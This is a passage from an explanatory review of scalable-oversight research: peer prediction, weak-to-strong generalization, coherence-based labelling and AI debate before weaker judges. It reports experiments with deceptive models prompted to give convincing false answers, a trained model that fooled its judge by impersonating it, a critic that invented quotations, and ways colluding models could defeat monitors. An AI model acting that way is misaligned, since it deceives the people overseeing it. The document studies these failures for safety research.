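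This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. But three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so the expert was mostly using honest answers to predict other honest answers.

In other tests, the method distinguished honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert. It still worked when they were more than 100 times larger, while direct grading did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the size gap helps because an expert that can solve the problem hardly needs the source's answer, while a weak expert relies on it, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

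The trend is uneven across expert sizes. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion.

A further test asked whether the scores identified correct answers. The table gives the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was right.

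| Size of expert or judge, in billions of parameters | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A developer who has a capable judge would do better to use that judge, and peer prediction is more attractive when every available judge is weak. Even the best correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness is low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but that can't fully explain it. With evenly spread scores and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would be 0.87 if every right answer scored above every wrong one.

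Averaging the scores by subject gives a much stronger correlation with accuracy, 0.50 overall. The correlation is about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method may therefore be least reliable for questions on which informed people disagree.

### Agreeing on something other than the truth

The main objection to all these methods is that participants can coordinate on an answer that is predictable but not true. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading one another's essays, who can all base their grades on an essay's length instead of reading it.

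Suppose half the essays deserve a pass, and careful readers agree on 80% of them. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, a careful reader earns 0.47 when she agrees with the other reader and loses 0.92 when she doesn't, for an average of 0.19 per essay. If the readers instead pass the longer half of the essays without reading them, they always agree and earn log(1/0.5) = 0.69 per essay, more than three times as much.

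This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report. Real students have several, including their opinion of the essay and its length. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that honesty always earns the highest score if the method uses only participants' reports and the distribution of their information is unknown. Such a method can't distinguish the information it is meant to collect from an easier substitute. Language models have many possible substitutes because they share training data, habits of style and some of the same mistakes.

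Theorists have tried to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to reward honesty more than any other equilibrium when each person's private information is a yes or no. But people usually know more than they can report. A reviewer who must choose between "sound" and "unsound" may be 55% or 95% sure. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show that most equilibria of several well-known methods fail in such cases. They propose a more robust method with more stable equilibria.

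Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who lies alone, not a group that colludes. Their experiments answer part of this objection. Weak experts still tended to do better when the participants came from different model families, or when equal numbers were honest and deceptive, so the method wasn't just rewarding similarity to an honest majority. It also worked on a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

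They then varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive participants had instructions to give false but convincing answers, but none to agree on the same ones. Models that had learned through training to coordinate could be much harder to catch.

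Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against a trusted source. For example, a teaching assistant grades a few randomly chosen essays. Students grading their peers earn more on those essays if their grades match the assistant's, and receive a flat reward for the rest. With enough checks, honest grading is each student's best strategy whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that this needs fewer trusted grades than combining the same checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined. On a superhuman task, however, a developer may have no one who can provide trusted grades.

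## Drawing out what a strong model already knows

The model itself might be the trusted source. A model that can write a complex program has probably also learned to tell whether a program does what the user asked for. Its developer then only has to show it that this is the question she wants answered, not teach it how to answer, and labels with many mistakes may be good enough for that. If so, a person could supervise a model on tasks that she can't do well herself.

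Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs as good or bad and gets 700 right. If her 300 mistakes are random, the rule "good means doing what the user asked" matches 700 of her labels, and no other simple rule is likely to match more. A model that adopts this rule will be right more often than she is. But suppose her mistakes all come from accepting any program with tidy comments. The rule "good means doing what the user asked or having tidy comments" then matches all 1,000 labels, and a model that adopts it will repeat all her mistakes.

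### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
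3. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it scores 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

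The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. An addition to the training raised this to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the addition as reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions, which makes it less likely to follow a label that contradicts them. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the work, the student came close to the level of GPT-3.5 and was right even on hard problems where the small model had failed.

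The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the task developers most need for training chatbots. None of the improvements worked in every setting. The researchers also checked their methods against gold labels many times while developing them, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. A developer with no gold labels could not have tuned the methods this way, or even calculated the performance gap recovered. Other researchers have since looked for better methods, and Anthropic has given the problem to automated AI researchers.

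Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. First, the student had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to reach. Second, the student had little reason to learn how small models go wrong, but it would know a lot about how people go wrong. It might therefore copy a human supervisor's weakness for tidy comments much more easily than GPT-2's mistakes.

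### Which mistakes the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the difference between random and systematic mistakes mathematically. In their model, a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. One of their examples compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. If the student can't represent the largest part of that error, its own squared error is 3. If it can, its squared error is 6, which is worse than its supervisors'.

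Unlabelled data can't show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the supervisors give identical answers to every question and the student learns the same thing. In one world, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its first supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Telling the two worlds apart requires at least a few gold labels. The results cover only simple learners whose output is a linear function of the labels. Language models don't fit that description, but a more complicated student is unlikely to solve the problem.

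Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can draw out existing knowledge in a small two-layer neural network. They assume that the network has already narrowed the search for the feature it needs from a space of d dimensions to one of s dimensions, and that the weak labels only have to identify the right direction within the smaller space. The number of training examples needed then grows roughly as s^1.5. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, whereas a network without this prior knowledge would need at least about 10,000.

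The proof assumes that the supervisor's direction is already almost exactly right, and it guarantees only that the student finds the right direction to within an error that depends on the supervisor's error. It explains how good but imperfect labels can identify a task, but not how a student could overcome a supervisor's serious misconception.

A student can also go wrong where its supervisor gives no useful guidance. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, trained Llama models on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot responses, mostly about avoiding harm. They looked for errors in which the student was confidently wrong, with less than 25% confidence in the better response, while the supervisor was close to guessing, with between 25% and 75%. The supervisor could not have corrected these errors.

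Across the study's eight combinations of dataset and training method, what Osooli and colleagues call "blind-spot deception" made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. The highest figure came from a supervisor and student both trained with reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, the worst pair had a supervisor trained on examples of good responses, so neither way of training the supervisor was reliably safer. Despite the name, the measure detects only confident mistakes and gives no evidence that the student was trying to mislead anyone.

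The share of these errors was highest where the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.929. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning, though they call the evidence exploratory. Some of the correlation probably follows from how these errors are defined. In the pair with the least variation, the student's confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so few of its answers could have fallen below 25%.

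### Learning when to trust the teacher

A developer could try to remove any bad labels from the supervisor before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this using the thousands of internal numbers that the weak model computes while writing an answer. These numbers can contain signs of a mistake even when the answer sounds confident. Using questions with gold labels, the researchers train a small network, the trust function, to predict from these numbers whether the weak model's answer is right. They then apply it to questions without gold labels and train the student on the answers it scores highest.

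The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. The "random" students learned from weak labels chosen without the trust function, although the maths examples were matched for difficulty.

| Task and student | Weak teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
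| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The first row shows how the performance gap recovered can overstate how well a method works. With random weak labels, the OLMo2 student would score (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83. But it was right 73.8% of the time before any training, which would already score 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student instead. By this measure, random weak labels produced 12% of the improvement that gold labels did, and trusted labels produced 96%.

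The maths result is less impressive than it looks, because random weak labels already gave 84% of the improvement that gold labels did, and the trust function only raised this to 91%.

In chess, one student learned more from trusted weak labels than from gold ones. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the student trained on the trusted puzzles with gold moves instead of the weak model's, it solved 43.6%, almost as many as with the weak model's moves. The trust function tended to choose easier puzzles, but random puzzles of the same difficulty didn't help this student. Some gold labels were also not the best moves available. When the trust function kept a move that didn't match the gold label, a chess engine often rated that move above the official solution.

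Each student then served as the teacher for a larger model. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The chess experiments do not show what happens without gold labels, because the trust function had learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection. The other two tests come closer to showing this. For general knowledge, the trust function learned from one exam and chose labels for five others, and 98% of the labels it kept were right. But the trust function became less reliable when the form of the question changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A developer with an unsolved research question may have no labelled questions similar enough to train a trust function on.

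### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization, a method that uses no labels from a supervisor. The method searches for a set of labels that fit together so well that the model can predict each one from the others. The model then trains on those labels.

The method scores every possible set of labels using U = αP − I. P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given its example and all the other labelled examples. I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. These contradictions are much simpler than those in the consistency checks on forecasts. For instance, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

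Suppose the model has to label four statements as true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

Calling all four true would create two contradictions. Calling only the first and fourth true would create none, but they would be an odd pair, because someone who thinks lying is harmless probably wouldn't object to cheating. Calling only the second and fourth true gives labels that make each other more likely and also fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

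Trying every combination is impossible with thousands of examples, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the permitted combinations of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
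4. Compare the score of the whole set with its score before the change. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen, usually undo the change, but sometimes keep it.
5. Return to step 2.

Keeping some bad changes stops the search from settling too early on a mediocre set of labels. With the published settings, the method starts with about a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5, and that chance falls to about 2% after 1,000 steps.

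The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on labels from different sources. For the preference task, the researchers used ordinary human labels for training and a majority vote of four people as the correct answer in the test.

| Task | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
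| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The last task, guessing an author's gender, is the closest to a superhuman one. Five annotators got only 60% of the test pairs right, and 53.8% of the pairs they labelled for training, which is barely better than chance. The model was right about 80% of the time without their help. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study what the model already knew, not to find a better way to guess gender.

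They were suspicious of such good results, so they removed the gold labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They couldn't rule out that Llama had seen some of the test questions in its original training. But models learned less from equally accurate labels with mistakes placed at random, which suggests that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, follow a concept the model already has.

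The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Overall, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Another reward model produced these scores, so a higher score may not mean a more correct answer.

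To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word, and asked the model which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It relies on agreement among the model's own answers, and nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors mentioning the sun, so even one label from this user would have been more informative.

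The user in this example would notice the problem after reading a few labels. She would have a much harder time noticing if the model's labels followed a concept close to the one she wanted, such as "what most experts believe" instead of "what is true". The two concepts give the same labels on most questions and differ on exactly those where nobody could correct the model. An earlier method, which searched a model's internal numbers for answers that were merely consistent, reached only 63% on the test of common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to other features that satisfy the consistency rules as well as truth does. Requiring the labels to predict one another helps a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the method finds the concept of truth.

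### Why coherent labels might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation for why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the whole set, calculated one answer at a time, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant that conditions each answer on all the others.

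A set of answers with a high probability also has a short description, because an efficient code gives likely things short descriptions. Looking for coherent answers is therefore a form of regularization, which means favouring simple solutions so that a learner doesn't just memorise its training examples. The preference for simple solutions comes from the model's original training, so the method reuses what the model learned from human text and isn't really free of supervision.

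Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries. The other 70% divide equally between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and independently between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, even though mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food. That combination has a probability of 0.3 and takes 1.74 bits to describe, whereas mustard with ketchup has a probability of 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits.

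The most coherent set of answers has the best chance of being entirely right, but another set can contain more right answers on average. In the example, someone who guesses mayonnaise for both foods is right about each one 30% of the time, while someone who guesses mustard for one and ketchup for the other is right about each 35% of the time.

The main theorem is about a learner with some gold labels and many unlabelled questions. It shows that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring length with the model that most closely approximates the real source of the answers. In practice this is a large pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues note that this choice maximises a lower limit on accuracy, and that the theorem doesn't show that coherence works better than other methods.

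The guarantees can also be loose. Suppose a set of answers takes 100 bits to describe and the developer has 1,000 gold labels. According to another theorem by Qiu and colleagues, she can be 95% sure that the answers' accuracy on all questions is within about 32 percentage points of their accuracy on the labelled ones. She would need about 10,000 labels to get within 10 points. For methods that use no gold labels, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

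They also tried increasing coherence directly. A small Llama model answered 100 school maths problems, then answered them repeatedly over 40 rounds with some of its other answers in view. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, with most of the improvement coming in the first 20 rounds or so before it levelled off. On new problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a developer without gold labels couldn't tell which round that was.

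### From answers to reasoning

Most of these results are only about answers. Burns and colleagues trained students to choose labels or moves, the trust functions estimate whether a final answer is right, and Osooli and colleagues compared preferences between whole responses. None of these experiments shows that a student can give sound reasons.

For the maths task in the table for internal coherence maximization, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps of each solution against a reference. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right, so the method's 77.0% partly reflects how well it judges rationales. But the method judges each solution as a whole and doesn't show which step is wrong.

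*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to grade individual steps of reasoning about genetics questions, such as whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. A small model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning with more than four million steps, far too many for biologists to check, so two kinds of weak supervisor labelled the steps. A larger model judged each step under three different prompts. Smaller models also continued the reasoning from each step eight times, and the step counted as good if about half of the continuations reached the right answer. A majority vote then decided each step's label.

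To find the most reliable labels, Chan and colleagues check whether the supervisors agree about a step and whether they agree about the 20 steps most similar to it. The second check can also require that the similar steps involve similar genes. Together, the checks divide the steps into four groups, from those with both kinds of agreement to those with neither.

In tests, the trained grader chose the best of eight chains of reasoning for each question. It averaged an F1 score of 68.5 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A majority vote among the eight answers averaged 57.8, and the best existing grader of steps averaged 58.6. On a type of cell absent from its training, the grader scored 64.0 when trained on all 351,000 chains and about 64.5 when trained on 100,000 chains chosen to balance the four groups.

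Labels with more agreement weren't always more useful. On a separate task about genetic variants and disease, one version of the grader scored 86.1 when trained only on steps with both kinds of agreement, and 89.5 when trained only on steps with neither. Using a different measure of gene similarity reversed the order. Chan and colleagues suggest that some disputed steps were difficult rather than wrong.

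The method comes closer than the others to supervising rationales, but it needs the correct answer to every question. The judging model has that answer when it grades a step, and a continuation counts as a success only if it reaches it. Many of the questions have just two possible answers, so a continuation can succeed by luck after a worthless step. The test counts correct final answers, and no biologist checked whether the chosen reasoning was sound. The experiment therefore shows that grading steps helps select correct answers, but not that the grades themselves are correct.

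Qiu and colleagues tested coherence on written solutions without using gold labels to score them. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related, difficult maths problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then estimated the probability of each solution, first alone and then together with the others in its group. The deceptive solutions looked more probable than the honest ones when assessed alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did, so comparing the two estimates could distinguish honest from deceptive solutions even though the small model could not have solved the problems.

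This resembles the peer-prediction experiments, in which a small model also detected deception by larger ones. The result is preliminary, and the method was compared with a weak alternative. That alternative was the small model's estimate of how probable a text is, which doesn't measure whether the text is correct. Each group was also entirely honest or entirely deceptive, so the test doesn't show whether the method could pick out one false solution among four honest ones. It also doesn't show whether the method could catch a model that kept its false solutions consistent with one another.

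## Having models argue before a weaker judge

A coherence test might miss a set of false solutions that support one another, but an equally able model could still find the mistakes if rewarded for doing so. Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than producing a good one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested models on coding and logic problems. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems were right about 76% to 91% of the proposed answers they judged, although guessing would be right about half the time.

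A judge who reads a rationale without help has to find its flaws herself, perhaps in a subject she barely understands. A capable opposing model can find them for her, so she only has to check whether its objections are correct. The opponent also improves as models do, while the judge doesn't. A rationale that survives a capable opponent's objections therefore deserves more trust than one she has only read.

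How much more a judge should trust a rationale that survives the debate depends on the opponent. Suppose half of all rationales are sound, and an opponent persuades the judge to reject 80% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then 82% of the surviving rationales are sound (0.45/0.55). If the opponent persuades her to reject the same share of both, survival is no evidence that a rationale is sound.

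### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, whose verdict rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Each model can attack any part of the other's argument, so the dispute should narrow to a point the judge can settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has made a large change to a program:

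1. A second model, the reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The coding model traces the function step by step and defends the value.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, in which the function calls a library of existing code.
4. The coding model cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

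The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the program, but this checks only one fact. Her verdict is a good guide to the whole change only if the reviewer attacked the weakest point it could find and the coding model gave its best defence.

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer unopposed, though the judge may be able to ask questions. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses the answer, usually so that it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers. Critique adds a second model that lists the flaws it finds in an answer, but the two models don't argue about them.

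### Arguments that neither side can refute

Debate works only if the honest side can find the false step in the other side's argument. The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find it. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how debate can fail without that assumption, a failure researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them, so he has to guess which range contains one. She then splits the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.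 If he ever picks a range without a factor, all her remaining claims are true and she wins.

The debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments, so training might well lead models to use them.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For the program, they would have to write documentation explaining every piece of the code.

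### Making the accuser point to the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short exchanges but changes who has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and defends its view in the next round. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses. A person judges only the last subclaim.

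Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true one, as it probably will, the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that subclaim into ten more, the estimator divides the 10% chance of error among them, and its estimate for the next one picked is probably off by only about one point. The prover gets very little reward because it can't locate the error.

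Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things, in a July 2026 version that corrects an error in the original main theorem:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn the conclusion.
- Against any dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average, even if the argument is unstable. It needs more computing than the prover by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the steps have to be small.

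The researchers measure instability with a number, ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, one wrong step, or a hundredth of the total, is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

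*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this number in a simpler protocol. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it never has to work out which subclaims are false. The process repeats until a person can check what is left.

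If the original claim is false, each run has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing the defender, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so 191 runs, each needing one human check, give at least a 95% chance of exposing the defender. If there are 99 papers or other subclaims at each step, checking everything would take 970,299 human checks.

Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the other model does, and this holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, and the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

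These are strong results, but both protocols reject or gain nothing from many good arguments. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one bad paper would overturn it, so the challenger would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that depends so precisely on fuzzy judgements. This is reasonable for a literature review, but an ordinary proof also depends on every step being correct. The theorems also define the judge's answer to the final question as correct, so they offer no protection against the judge's biases.

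### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives better labels for training. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In open consultancy, the strong model defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view.

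The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges with correct verdicts had done their own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate, in points | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
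| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The improvement in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why some pairs succeeded, because they tested only five.

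Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those that read the full debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by using the judge's verdicts to train a model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered competition maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the answers were right. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant.

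With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on gold labels reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned some bad habits. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more when the judge rejected them, so it eventually stopped conceding and often quibbled about the wording of the problem. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply helped considerably, unlike in Elasky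 and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge.

In both experiments, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so the results provide only indirect evidence that debate identifies sound rationales.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5,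 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements over three turns.

Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among people who consulted a single model with an assigned answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the debate group gained 15 correct answers and the other group lost two. This is encouraging, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The final difference of about nine points between the groups could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is not far above what guessing would achieve.

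Judgements were more reliable when people were confident in them. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements of people who had read debates, and of the 27.6% made with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may be due to chance. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little.

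Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic, but to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Under these instructions, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew which answer the model preferred. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions.

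In the second study, 106 paid freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Another ten people worked without any AI help and also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

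### Why the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with debate. In assigned consultancy, a judge who always accepts the model's answer is right only 50% of the time, so debate is 20 points more accurate. In open consultancy, if the model is right 75% of the time, the same judge is too, so debate is five points less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues, who used open consultancy, wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' result doesn't provide one, because they used assigned consultancy.

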